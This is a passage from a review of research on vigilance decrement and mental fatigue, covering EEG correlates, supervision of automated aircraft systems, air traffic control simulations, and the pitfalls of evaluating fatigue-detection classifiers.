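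Over the first 60 minutes, participants' sensitivity fell by 0.053 on A′, an index similar to d′ that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Most of the fall came in the first 30 minutes. Participants then received an unexpected message offering €30 to anyone who outperformed at least 65% of the others in the final 20 minutes. In the next ten minutes, they regained 0.024, nearly half of what they had lost, and their hit rate rose by almost 8 percentage points. In the last ten minutes, sensitivity dropped to its lowest level, 0.062 below the start. False alarms were rare, at about 3%, so changes in how cautiously people responded may have contributed to these figures.

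The EEG measure that followed performance most closely was the consistency of theta timing. Each line triggered a brief theta response. The researchers measured whether, at a given moment after a line appeared, this response was always at the same point in its cycle, or phase. For n events, where φ is the phase on each one, the index is

ITPC = |Σ exp(iφ)| / n

Each phase can be pictured as an arrow of length 1, and the index (inter-trial phase clustering) is the length of the average arrow. Two arrows pointing the same way give 1, two at right angles give 0.71 and two pointing in opposite directions give 0.

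Phase consistency fell as sensitivity fell, and was higher for detected lines than for missed ones. After the offer, it recovered over the left rear of the head (by 0.78 standard deviations) and the middle of the frontal region (by 0.68). The increase over the right rear was not quite statistically significant. Theta power after each line declined over the session and did not change significantly after the offer, though the evidence that it stayed the same was modest.

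This decline in theta power does not necessarily contradict the increases in the longer recordings, because the two analyses measured different things. Boksem and colleagues measured ongoing theta, and their result barely changed when they subtracted the activity evoked by the letters. Reteig and colleagues measured theta after each line relative to theta just before it. For example, if ongoing theta rises from 10 to 12 while theta after each line reaches 15 both times, the measured response shrinks from a 50% increase to a 25% increase. Arnau and colleagues reported in 2021 that time on task has opposite effects on task-related and task-unrelated theta. Whether a study finds a rise or a fall in theta power may therefore depend on its baseline.

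The recovery in performance, like the effect of Mackworth's telephone message, counts against the simplest version of depletion. Reteig and colleagues still allow that depletion may explain the rest of the decline, since performance fell again although people rated themselves about as motivated as at the start. The ratings support that argument only weakly. On a 7-point scale, motivation rose by 2.1 points after the offer but then fell by 1.3, ending 0.76 below its level at the start of the task. That difference was not significant, but the data did not favour equality either, so part of the final drop in performance may reflect fading motivation.

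The message also gave people a pause of up to a minute, and no comparison group had the pause without the offer. Reteig and colleagues doubt that rest explains the improvement. They cite an experiment by Ross and colleagues in which a one-minute break helped after 20 minutes of a similar task but not after 30.

Results from other reward experiments are mixed. Reteig and colleagues list several in which an unexpected late reward restored accuracy or speed, sometimes completely. But those experimenters measured performance only once after the offer, so they could not have seen it fall again. In two other studies, where people earned rewards trial by trial, larger rewards did not slow the decline. Small, repeated payments may lose their appeal during the session.

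Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Attention for a Prolonged Duration Affects Dynamic Organizations*, reanalysed the 80-minute recordings to examine how activity was synchronized across electrodes. The networks they identified weakened with time on task, and most recovered after the offer. A beta network over the right sensorimotor cortex recovered only briefly, and its counterpart on the left did not recover. These results provide limited confirmation because they come from the same 21 people. The team also selected networks partly because they correlated with behaviour, so the networks were likely to recover when behaviour did.

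### Strategy, motivation and beta rhythms

The experiment by Hanzal and colleagues did include a comparison group. After the eighth block, the experimenters told half the participants that the best performer in one more block would win £50. They told the others only that there would be one more block. People without the incentive slowed down, while those with it kept their speed. The incentive had no clear effect on errors or sensitivity, but there had been no decline in accuracy for it to reverse.

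Beta power over left frontal and parietal areas fell in the motivated group between the last two blocks, but did not change significantly in the unmotivated group. Alpha power showed no such effect. The comparison included 12 motivated and 18 unmotivated people, and the researchers acknowledge that it was underpowered. The groups' performance also differed by chance before anyone heard about the prize, so the beta result needs replication.

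Young adults responded in 429 milliseconds on average and wrongly clicked for 24.5% of the 3s and 6s, while older adults took 568 milliseconds and wrongly clicked for 7.7%. Both groups kept to this pattern throughout, so the older adults' slower responses reflected a preference for accuracy more than fatigue. The groups also differed in a separate beta signal, a drop in power over the front and centre of the head around a movement, followed by a rebound. Older adults had a deeper drop and a later rebound. The age difference also appeared when people correctly withheld a click, so movement alone cannot explain it.

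This beta signal increased with time on task in both groups. Among older adults, those who sped up more had a larger increase, but the signal was unrelated to changes in errors. Hanzal and colleagues interpret it as a marker of response strategy, but they did not measure strategy separately or tell people to adopt one. If they are right, a change in beta over a long session may mean that someone has changed how they do the task, even if their attention has not weakened.

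### Event-related potentials

In the three-hour letter task, Boksem and colleagues also examined the brain's response to each display on trials without errors. P1, a positive peak about 100 to 160 milliseconds after the letters appeared, did not change over the session, but the negative N1 peak that follows it became smaller. A later negative response, N2b, was at first much larger for letters on the relevant diagonal than on the irrelevant one. By the end, letters on the irrelevant diagonal produced an equally large N2b. The researchers concluded that people had become worse at selecting what mattered for their goal, while stimuli automatically drew their attention as much as before.

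Faber, Maurits and Lorist (2012), in *Mental Fatigue Affects Visual Selective Attention*, also found that time on task affected how people processed irrelevant information. For two hours, 17 people responded to a target surrounded by distracting items called flankers. The effect of flanker size on the ERPs gradually weakened, while the effect of target size stayed constant.

In *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, Haubert, Walsh and colleagues (2018) used a task closer to a traditional watch. Thirty-two people monitored a simulated radar display for 40 minutes, looking for pairs of aircraft on a collision course. A display appeared every two seconds, and only 3.3% called for a response. Between the first and second halves, sensitivity (d′) fell from 3.62 to 3.16, and the response criterion rose from 0.28 to 0.47, meaning people became more reluctant to respond.

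The analysis focused on P3b, a positive response that usually peaks 300 milliseconds or more after an event and is largest for rare events that matter. Researchers commonly link it to categorizing what one has seen. In the second half, P3b was smaller and peaked later, at 625 milliseconds instead of 594. People with a larger drop in P3b also tended to lose more sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.41. This accounts for about 17% of the variation between people, so P3b is a weak guide to any one person's performance, though it is a better-documented correlate of the decrement than theta or alpha power.

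The correlation may also arise partly from how the analysts averaged the responses. They grouped them by whether an event was critical, and did not compare hits with misses. In *The Neuro Patterns Prior to Error Responses in Long-Lasting Working Memory Task*, P3 was smaller on trials that ended in an error. If the same holds for missed aircraft, people who miss more will have a smaller average P3b even if their response to detected aircraft has not changed. The drop was not significantly larger for critical events than for harmless ones, so it may reflect a general change in responding.

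Variable timing could also reduce the average. When a brain response comes earlier on some trials and later on others, the peaks don't line up, so the average is flatter than the individual responses. Phase consistency fell during the 80-minute task, which shows that timing can become less regular during a watch, although that measure concerned an earlier brain response. Haubert and colleagues averaged P3b over a quarter of a second, which reduces the problem, but very late responses would still fall outside that window.

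Findings on N1 conflict. It shrank in the letter task and the 80-minute line task but grew in the radar task. Haubert and colleagues measured it over the front, centre and parietal part of the head, while the other teams used electrodes nearer the visual cortex, so the teams may have recorded different processes. Haubert and colleagues interpret the increase as extra effort to stay attentive, and therefore attribute the smaller P3b to the task becoming harder as people tired. Reteig and colleagues suggest that the decrease in their own task may be habituation, a weaker response to a repeated stimulus. The offer of money did not change N1, so it did not support the idea that N1 measures effort. If the larger N1 does not reflect extra effort, the smaller P3b could equally mean that people were trying less hard.

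Brain responses to mistakes can also change before performance does. In *Sustained Attention is Associated with Error Processing Impairment*, people spent an hour on a vigilance task and also did a task with four possible responses. Fatigue reduced the error-related negativity, a brief brain response to one's own mistake, but performance did not decline significantly. The researchers suggest that motivation may have compensated for the fatigue, or that the fatigue was too mild to affect performance.

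## Supervising automated aircraft systems in simulators

In the radar, letter and line tasks, people searched for signals themselves. Someone supervising an automated system mostly watches it make decisions and has to notice when one is wrong. The job combines sustained monitoring with verification, which means judging whether an output is correct, whoever or whatever produced it.

### Judging an automated system's choices

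In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) recorded EEG while people supervised a simulated aircraft that steered itself around obstacles. One obstacle lay directly ahead and five lay off the flight path. The system announced whether it would turn left or right, and the picture froze. A second later, the person could click to say whether the choice was correct or would lead to another obstacle. The aircraft then turned as announced, whatever the person had answered, and a message showed whether it had avoided every obstacle.

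The team analysed data from 18 people, who each did the task on two days for about 75 minutes a day, with a break after every 25 trials. The researchers made the system choose wrongly in 40% of each person's 300 trials so that they would have enough errors for their EEG averages. A trial took about 30 seconds, so with a 1% error rate, each person would have needed about 100 hours to see the same 120 errors.

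People judged 97.6% of the choices correctly, and their accuracy did not change significantly between the beginning and end of a session. But sleepiness rose from 3.7 to 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 9, and boredom rose from 4.1 to 6.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. The steady accuracy is weak evidence that supervision did not impair them, because they made only about seven mistakes in 300 trials and had unlimited time to answer. Even a more confusing arrangement of obstacles, which people rated as harder, did not lower their accuracy.

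Theta power in the first 440 milliseconds or so after each announcement was lower in the last two blocks of a session than in the first two. When the researchers analysed the system's correct and wrong choices separately, the fall was significant only for wrong choices. They had excluded trials that people misjudged, so theta fell even for errors that people detected. At the start of a session, theta was also higher after wrong choices than after correct ones. By the end, this difference was no longer significant, although people still told wrong choices from correct ones as well as before.

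The fall was significant after errors but not after correct choices, which does not prove that the two falls differed in size. Errors were also fewer, with at most 40 per person at each end of the sessions, compared with 60 correct choices. Other EEG measures showed no simple decline. The event-related potentials did not change with time on task. Power in the lower alpha band fell just after the announcement but rose about half a second later when the system had chosen correctly.

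Somon and colleagues describe the fall in theta as a degradation of monitoring, but they also acknowledge that people may have become used to the task. At first, people did not know how often the system would err. By the end, they had seen dozens of errors and may have needed less effort to evaluate each one. Because accuracy held steady, this explanation is at least as plausible as failing attention. Comparing the two days might help to distinguish them, since fatigue should disappear overnight and let theta recover, whereas the effects of learning should partly remain. The published analysis, however, averaged the two days together.

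The brain's response to an error may also depend on who made it. Somon and colleagues cite earlier work on the P300, a late positive brain response similar to the P3b in the radar study. It was smaller when people observed an error by an automated system than one by a human. The researchers link this to complacency, in which people check a system less because they trust it. If so, experiments in which people watch for their own or colleagues' mistakes may overstate how strongly the brain responds to a machine's mistakes.

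### Why one kind of theta can fall while another rises

In the aircraft study, Somon and colleagues found a fall in the theta response to each event, measured relative to a baseline, as Reteig and colleagues did in the 80-minute line task. Boksem and colleagues and Wascher and colleagues measured the ongoing theta rhythm and found that it rose over several hours of work. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the response to each event can shrink even as the ongoing rhythm grows.

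Dasari, Shou and Ding (2017), in *ICA-Derived EEG Correlates to Mental Fatigue, Effort, and Workload*, analysed 16 two-hour sessions of another simulated aviation task, air traffic control, performed by eight people. The ongoing frontal theta rhythm increased significantly with time on task in 13 sessions and decreased significantly in one. Somon and colleagues did not report this rhythm, so nobody knows whether it rose in their participants while the response to errors fell.

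### Directing air traffic for up to two hours

Krishnan, Dasari and Ding (2014) studied air traffic control in *EEG Correlates of Fluctuation in Cognitive Performance*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Ten male students with no experience of the job directed simulated aircraft without automation to make decisions for them. Three new aircraft appeared each minute. The students had to activate each one and steer it to an airport or exit, while keeping it away from other aircraft and a restricted area. They did four sessions on separate days, lasting 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes.

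The researchers reported that people took longer to activate and route aircraft after about 60 to 80 minutes. Theta, alpha and beta power rose along the midline of the head, from the frontal to the parietal area. They concluded that performance and EEG both deteriorated at about 70 minutes, the same estimate their laboratory had reached in Dasari, Crowe and colleagues (2010), *EEG Pattern Analysis for Physiological Indicators of Mental Fatigue*.

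The figure of 70 minutes is less certain than this agreement suggests. The researchers saw a shift between 50 and 90 minutes in most people's recordings, then searched the period from 40 to 100 minutes for the largest change between neighbouring ten-minute segments. Random fluctuations would also produce a largest change somewhere in that period, on average near the middle, at 70 minutes. The times they found in the two-hour session ranged from 50 to 94 minutes and averaged 72.

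The experimenters also stopped at 60 minutes to check the electrodes, which took five to ten minutes. They lost about ten minutes of EEG and acknowledge that the interruption, which was unrelated to the task, affected people's alertness. The reported shift coincides with this interruption. Better contact between the electrodes and the scalp after the check could also have changed the recording, even if brain activity stayed the same.

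The performance results have a similar weakness. Krishnan and colleagues compared later segments with each person's best segment from the first 50 minutes. Against such a good baseline, someone whose speed merely fluctuated would usually look slower afterwards. In the two-hour session, response times differed significantly from this baseline for seven of the ten people at some point between 60 and 80 minutes. In the final ten minutes, they differed significantly for only two of the eight people with data. The researchers suggest that people recovered by making an extra effort or because they expected to finish soon.

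Errors did not increase steadily with session length either. The hourly rates below are the reported averages divided by the length of each session.

| Session | Crashes | Crashes per hour | Warnings | Warnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.40 | 2.8 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 60 minutes | 3.67 | 3.7 | 3.33 | 3.3 |
| 90 minutes | 6.67 | 4.4 | 9.80 | 6.5 |
| 120 minutes | 4.50 | 2.3 | 6.80 | 3.4 |

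The two-hour session had the lowest hourly crash rate. If people did the sessions in order of length, practice may have hidden some of the effect of fatigue. Scores on seven short cognitive tests did not consistently fall from before to after each session either, although Krishnan and colleagues note that switching tasks may have revived people.

The researchers judged the match between EEG and performance by comparing graphs by eye, and gave no correlation coefficient. The study supports the finding that alpha and theta power tend to rise during long, active work, but it does not establish that controllers reach a turning point after 70 minutes.

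The 2017 study from the same laboratory examined how to distinguish a tired operator from a busy one, which the earlier recordings had left unresolved. Dasari and colleagues removed the gradual trend over the session, then compared the minutes with the most aircraft on the screen to those with the fewest. With more aircraft, frontal theta rose, while alpha fell over central, parietal and occipital areas. Theta and alpha both rose with time on task, so alpha, but not theta, distinguished the two conditions in this task.

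This distinction will be harder to make when traffic increases as the operator tires, because the two effects on alpha may cancel out. The sample was also small, and the team excluded two of the original ten people because they had 41 to 94 crashes per session, compared with an average of 3 for the others. Data from these two might have shown whether the EEG pattern holds in people who are struggling, for whom a warning would be most useful.

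### Missing a single automation failure

In both simulations, people had to respond often. But a reliable automated system may run for hours without needing anything from its supervisor and then fail once. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested how well people catch such a failure in a 30-minute session.

One group did three flight tasks at once: tracking, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. A second group only monitored the same engine display, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. The group with three tasks was worse at noticing the single failure of the automation than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control. In that group and the vigilance group, more people caught the failure during the first ten minutes than during the last ten. The group that only monitored the engine display did equally well in both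 periods.

Performance declined in the simplest task and in the busiest one, but not in the complex monitoring task on its own, so the results don't fit a rule that more demanding work always produces a larger decrement. The busy group may have missed failures because tracking and fuel management drew attention away from the engines, while people doing the simple task may have had too little to hold their interest. The experiment cannot establish these causes, because each session had one failure and so each person provided a single hit or miss. A miss could reflect a lapse, lower sensitivity or a stricter response criterion.

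An earlier experiment indicates that trust contributes to the loss. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at detecting failures in the constant system than in the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

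People in both conditions had been working for the same time, so time on task alone cannot explain that difference. A better explanation is that they learned what to expect from the system. If it has behaved consistently for 20 minutes and two other tasks need attention, it is reasonable to check it less often. This works well until the system fails, and people can do it without being tired. In a count of missed failures, such complacency can therefore look like a vigilance decrement.

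### Out of the loop

Even a supervisor who notices a failure may be unable to take over well if they have not stayed involved in what the system is doing. Human factors researchers call this being "out of the loop". People who fly an aircraft by hand learn about its current state by seeing and feeling how it responds to each action. When automation controls the aircraft, they must get that information from displays. If they stop following the displays closely, they have to work out what the system has been doing before they can correct it, often with little time left.

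According to Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, automation may reduce a pilot's awareness of the system and ability to return to manual control. These losses can occur separately, so a pilot may know what has gone wrong but have lost some manual skill, or may still fly well but act on an outdated understanding of the situation. Somon and colleagues connect out-of-the-loop problems with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people. Accidents of this size have several causes, so they illustrate the danger but are a poor measure of how much loss of involvement contributes.

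Somon and colleagues cite evidence that mind wandering becomes more frequent after 20 minutes of supervising an automated system. Their experiment probably kept people more involved than a real cockpit would, because the simulation stopped for every decision, waited for an answer and then reported the outcome. Nobody had to take control. The fall in theta may mark an operator who is out of the loop, as the researchers hope, but the experiment did not create that condition or test recovery from it.

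Hamann and colleagues expect the problem to become more important if airlines reduce crews. Under one proposal, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other rests, and under another, a single pilot would fly the whole flight with advanced automation. In both cases, the pilot would spend more time supervising and would lose the cross-check that a second pilot provides. Pilots may not notice their own attention declining, and the aircraft would have little behaviour from which to detect it when they make no control inputs for long periods.

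### Passive and active fatigue

Researchers distinguish two kinds of fatigue in this work. Active fatigue follows prolonged work that requires frequent decisions and adjustments, such as directing heavy traffic. Passive fatigue follows prolonged monitoring that requires few actions, such as watching an autopilot during a quiet cruise. Hamann and colleagues describe how either kind can leave a pilot out of the loop, passive fatigue through monotony and active fatigue through sustained demands.

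If the simulated air traffic task caused any fatigue, it was mainly active fatigue. The eight people in Dasari and colleagues' analysis clicked the mouse about 18 to 25 times a minute. We can learn little from such a task about a pilot who may not touch the controls for an hour. The conflict-avoidance study is somewhere between the two, since people made one simple judgement about every 30 seconds.

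Passive monitoring can still take effort. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested the proposal that people miss signals because they withdraw attention from the task. They measured workload with the NASA-TLX and stress with a separate questionnaire in two types of vigilance task, and concluded that the decline in detection over time reflects a limit on effortful attention. The workload ratings have the same weakness as those from the blood flow studies, because a bored person may also give high ones.

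The two kinds of fatigue call for different remedies. Handing part of the work to a machine should relieve someone who has too much to do, but it may worsen the fatigue of someone who has too little. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, studied moving tasks between the person and the machine during a session. Monitoring of the automation improved whether a model or the operator's performance determined the changes. Occasional manual work may help by restoring alertness, refreshing the person's picture of the system or reducing complacency, but the improvement in monitoring does not show which of these occurred.

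EEG cannot yet reliably distinguish active fatigue from passive fatigue. Alpha power rose both while students directed traffic and during Hanzal and colleagues' much less active number task. A crew could not tell from an alarm based on alpha alone whether to reduce the pilot's workload or increase it.

### From the simulator to the cockpit

The most consistent results in the review by Hamann and colleagues concern the moments before a lapse. In several EEG studies, alpha power rose before people made an error. In one, it rose over the right parietal cortex up to 20 seconds beforehand. In a version of Mackworth's clock test, it rose about 10 seconds before a missed signal, and the P3 response to ordinary clock movements shrank during the last 5 seconds. These findings are closer to what a warning system needs than an average rise over two hours, because they link the brain signal to a particular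 mistake.

A rise in alpha that often precedes an error may also occur many times when no error follows. To judge it as a warning sign, researchers would need to report how often it occurs without an error, as well as how often it comes before one.

Another method measures the brain's response to flickering lights. The visual cortex responds at the same frequency as the flicker, and the response is stronger when a person attends to the light. In a 45-minute clock test with a light flickering 14 times per second, this response weakened before lapses but did not drift over the session. Researchers could make each instrument flicker at a different rate to estimate which ones a pilot is attending to, including those outside the line of sight, whereas an eye tracker shows only where the pilot is looking. The flicker might distract or tire the pilot, so some teams have made it barely visible.

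Results from other instruments are less consistent. Average fNIRS readings conflict across studies, but several teams have shown with fNIRS that activity in different brain regions becomes less closely coordinated as people tire. Blinking usually increases with fatigue, though some studies find the opposite. The review lists both increases and decreases in how long the eyes rest on one point as signs of fatigue.

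Most of this evidence comes from simple laboratory tasks, and many fNIRS studies compare people only before and after the work. A cockpit system would have to follow changes continuously and process the data during the flight. It would also have to adjust to each pilot, perhaps with repeated calibration, because brain signals vary from day to day. Hamann and colleagues know of no hardware or software that fully meets these requirements and could go into a cockpit. The later section on detecting fatigue in one person covers attempts to do this with classifiers, including some that used recordings from train drivers.

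Some teams have recorded EEG and fNIRS in real aircraft, but vibration, electrical equipment, speech and head movements disturb EEG, and sunlight and acceleration can disturb fNIRS. Pilots would also have to wear a tight cap or headband for hours. The review recommends testing the measures on the ground first, then adding recordings to flight data, then using them for warnings, and only then using them to change the automation. Errors would become more serious at each step. In the last stage, a false alarm could lead the aircraft to take control from a capable pilot.

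Krishnan and colleagues tested students, and they say that researchers must repeat the study with working controllers in a more realistic simulator before applying the results to the profession. Experience could reduce the effort of routine decisions, but it could also make people more inclined to trust familiar automation, so results from students may err in either direction.

*Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* found that, in behavioural tests, working controllers' reactions slowed and their lapses of attention accumulated across shifts, especially at night, but they missed few signals. The paper's interpretation is that controllers traded speed for accuracy. Some impairment was present before the shift began, which suggests that controllers had not recovered from earlier sleep loss. A simulator study of rested students would not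 capture the effect of that sleep loss, however long the session lasted.

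## Detecting fatigue in one person from brain signals

To judge whether one person is tired at a given moment, researchers train classifiers on brain recordings labelled "fresh" or "tired" and then test them on recordings not used in training. A rise in average alpha power across 17 or 34 people is not enough to establish whether the controller now at the desk is tired. Some people in the group may have shown no change, and two rested people may differ more from each other than either does between the start and end of a shift.

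### New people and a new task

In *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, Kamrud, Borghetti and colleagues (2021) tested whether their networks could recognise the vigilance decrement in people and in a task that were both absent from the training data. They trained the networks on recordings from two tasks. In one, people looked for aircraft on a collision course, as in the radar study by Haubert and colleagues. In the other, people picked out the one pair of parallel lines in ten that differed from the rest. In the test task, people saw a shape every two seconds and pressed a key for a large circle, ignoring small circles and large squares.

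The best network used band power as its input. The team computed the average power in five frequency bands at each of 64 electrodes during the one second after each display, and the network classified these 320 values as "attentive" or "decrement".

To label the recordings, the team divided each task into quarters and scored each person's performance in each quarter:

BIS = z(accuracy) − z(response time)

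Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Someone one standard deviation more accurate and one standard deviation faster than average would score 1 − (−1) = 2. Scores trended downwards for every person in every task. The team therefore labelled every second of the first quarter "attentive" and every second of the last quarter "decrement", and left out the middle half.

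Fourteen people had complete recordings of the test task. The team trained the network seven times, leaving out two of the fourteen each time, and tested it on those two. It gave the right label 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 46% to 84% and beat chance for 9 of the 14 people. Two other networks, which received raw voltages instead of band power, reached 56% and 52%.

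The team's 95% interval for the best network's accuracy, 59% to 69%, treats one-second segments as independent observations. Treating the 14 people as the sample widens it to about 56% to 71%, which is still above chance. Nobody's accuracy was clearly below 50%. If the network had responded only to random drift in the recordings, it would have got the direction wrong about as often as right. Something in the EEG therefore seems to change in the same way in most people, across different tasks. The 64% accuracy is probably a little high, because the team chose the network's settings using results from the same test recordings.

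It is less clear what the network detected. Performance declined with time in every recording, so Kamrud and colleagues warn that the network may have detected only how long the task had lasted. Electrode gel dries and posture slackens over the same minutes, which could also change the recordings. Accuracy was nearly uncorrelated with the size of a person's decline (−0.09). The network was most accurate for the person with the second-smallest decline, and only 48% accurate for the person with the second-largest. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a network that detected the decline should be most accurate for the people who declined most. The researchers suggest adding tasks in which vigilance recovers, perhaps after a planned break, so that performance doesn't only decline with time.

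The timing makes the labels harder to interpret. The test task lasted about 12 minutes and came last in a two-hour session, after about 53 minutes of watching for collisions. The "attentive" segments therefore came from people who had already worked for about an hour. The "decrement" segments began only six minutes after the "attentive" ones ended.

Even taken at face value, 64% accuracy is too low for an alarm. Suppose the classifier is right 64% of the time in both states, and an operator spends a tenth of a shift in a decrement. In every 1,000 seconds it would raise 64 correct alarms and 324 false ones, so about one alarm in six would be right. Averaging over a minute or more could help for people whose states are classified better than chance, but not for the five for whom the network performed at chance. *Cross-Participant EEG-Based Assessment of Cognitive Workload Using Multi-Path Convolutional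 Recurrent Neural Networks* reports a workload experiment in which longer stretches of EEG raised average accuracy on new people but also widened the differences between them.

### Held-out moments and held-out people

Many published detectors score far above 64%, often because their developers tested them on the same people who supplied the training data. In one widely available dataset, 12 people drove a simulator for one to two hours, until their questionnaire answers indicated fatigue. Min and colleagues labelled five minutes near the start "normal" and the last five minutes "fatigue". They cut the recordings into one-second pieces, shuffled everyone's pieces together, trained a network on half and reported 96.8% accuracy on the rest.

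Kamrud, Borghetti and Schubert Kabban (2021) rebuilt this detector in *The Effects of Individual Differences, Non-Stationarity, and the Importance of Data Partitioning*. Its accuracy was 91% with shuffled pieces, but fell to 54% when they tested it only on people absent from the training data, although the amount of data was the same.

The gap arises because pieces of EEG from one person resemble each other much more than they resemble anyone else's, since people differ in their genes, their brain chemistry and the frequency of their main rhythms. After shuffling, almost every test piece has similar pieces in the training set from the same person and the same five minutes, and therefore with the same label. The network can score well by matching the test piece to those, without learning anything that tired people have in common. This fails for a new person, who has no EEG in the training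 set.

Invented alpha values for three people show how badly it can fail.

| | Fresh | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Person A (in training) | 10 | 14 |
| Person B (in training) | 20 | 26 |
| Person C (new) | 15 | 19 |

Suppose a classifier gives each reading the label of the nearest training reading. It will do very well on new readings from A and B. But C's fresh value of 15 is closest to A's tired 14, and C's tired value of 19 is closest to B's fresh 20. The classifier gets both wrong, even though alpha rose with fatigue in all three people. Subtracting each person's fresh value would solve the problem here, since the rises are 4, 6 and 4. In practice, this requires a recording from a time when the person was certainly fresh, and a baseline that stays the same afterwards.

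Kamrud and colleagues cite a review in which only 23 of 108 studies that built one model for many people kept the test people out of training. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, surveyed 63 papers on detecting medical conditions and found that most made the same mistake of testing models on people whose data was used in training. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, which used recordings from 121 children, conventional methods scored more than 24 percentage points lower when tested on children who were not in the training data.

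A detector that will only serve the people it was trained on, such as a pilot's personally calibrated headset, can fairly be tested on those same people, provided the test data come from another day. In *Convolutional Neural Network for Multi-Category Rapid Serial Visual Presentation BCI*, three people searched a rapid stream of pictures for cars. A network trained on one day's EEG and tested on another's was 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate than one trained and tested on the same day. Accuracy can also fall within a session, as it did in *Decoding of single-trial auditory mismatch responses for online perceptual monitoring and neurofeedback*, which lists electrode contact and the person's fatigue among the things that change.

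Both experiments decoded brief responses to pictures or sounds. Fatigue develops slowly, like the drift in the equipment, so correcting for the drift may also remove the sign of fatigue.

### From a train simulator to a railway

In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026) tested which signals still change as expected outside the laboratory. They compared 14 professional drivers in a simulator with six others on a real railway line closed to other traffic. Everyone drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a spoken N-back task and drove for another 15 minutes. Drivers also sounded the horn when they saw an orange target beside the track.

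The table gives the averages for the first and second drives. Heart rate variability (HRV), breathing rate and blink duration are in standard deviations from each driver's own average.

| Measure | Expected with fatigue | Simulator | Real train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness (1 to 9) | Rise | 3.21 → 5.50 | 2.17 → 3.33 |
| HRV | Rise | −0.35 → 0.32 | −0.31 → 0.32 |
| Breathing rate | Fall | 0.09 → −0.08 | 0.13 → −0.11 |
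| Frontal theta power | Rise | 5.87 → 5.81 | 6.77 → 5.37 |
| Parietal alpha power | Rise | 5.06 → 4.97 | 2.49 → 2.36 |
| Parietal beta power | Rise | 5.02 → 4.43 | 3.50 → 3.70 |
| Skin conductance peaks | Fall | 40.6 → 41.4 | 46.2 → 58.6 |
| Blink duration | Rise | −0.44 → −0.44 | −0.70 → −0.70 |
| Response time (seconds) | Rise | 4.51 → 3.68 | 11.65 → 3.46 |

Apart from the sleepiness ratings, only HRV and breathing rate changed as expected in both places. Theta and alpha did not rise in either, so the move to a real train cannot explain the lack of an increase. Responses became faster, probably through practice, and the real-train figure comes from only three drivers. Vibration interrupted USB connections, and using several sensors together overloaded the Bluetooth link. The eye tracker also produced usable data from only three of the six drivers, while the breathing belt worked for all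 six and the heart monitor for five.

Bosch and colleagues recommend HRV and breathing rate as the starting point for monitoring drivers. The evidence is weak, since none of the changes was statistically significant. The HRV result on the real train could not have reached significance, because with five drivers the two-sided form of their test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, even if all five change in the same direction. Slower breathing also tends to increase HRV, so the two signals are not independent. No group sat through the session without the memory task, so drivers may have just relaxed as they got used to the equipment.

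The EEG result is equally hard to interpret. On the sleepiness scale, 3 means "alert", so the real-train drivers were still alert on average after the memory task, and an EEG measure that showed no fatigue in them may have been correct. The task also required constant effort, while the researchers mainly wanted to detect the passive fatigue of supervising an automated train.

Many trains already have a cruder detector, the dead man's handle, which drivers must keep operating to show they are awake. Drivers can learn to do this automatically while paying little attention. In the simulator, the rate of missed activations hardly changed between drives, although sleepiness rose by more than two points.

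### When EEG and self-report disagree

The measures that could supply a classifier's labels can contradict each other. In *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had 19 people answer easy, medium and hard questions about charts and complete the NASA-TLX after each one. The researchers also estimated workload from EEG, using a separate network for each person, trained to distinguish theta-band signals recorded during an easy and a hard N-back task. People rated the medium and hard questions as more demanding than the easy ones, but the EEG estimates did not differ significantly between any of the levels.

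In some cases the EEG estimate was high and the rating low, which Yim and colleagues attribute to unconscious effort. They support this with maps showing more frontal theta in those cases. But the networks were trained on theta, so a high estimate would tend to go with high theta even if the estimate were wrong.

The networks' 99.38% accuracy offers little reassurance because they were tested on held-out moments from the same short memory session. When the team trained a network on 18 people and tested it on the nineteenth, accuracy averaged 50.62%, ranging from 0% to 99.94%. A score near 0% means the network separated the two states but reversed the labels, as in the invented example. Even a network that can tell two memory tasks apart may be unable to measure the effort of reading a chart.

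Duraisamy, Attygalle and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Adaptive Interfaces through EEG-derived and Self-reported Mental Workload Indicators*, found that an EEG measure of workload gave conflicting results depending on how it was calculated. Ten people solved crime puzzles with a fixed dashboard and ten with one that changed its colours, sizes and shapes as they worked. The group with the changing dashboard rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX (56.8 against 64.6 out of 100). Their theta power was higher as a share of theta and alpha combined (0.80 against 0.70), which would usually suggest more workload, though the difference was not significant. When the researchers expressed the same measure relative to a 15-second baseline, workload appeared lower in the group with the changing dashboard.

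Those two results are consistent if the second group already had a higher theta share before starting. In that case, the gap reflects differences between the people more than differences between the dashboards. The questionnaire result is also weaker than it looks, because the statistical test seems to include some people more than once. It has about 36 degrees of freedom, twice as many as are possible with 20 people.

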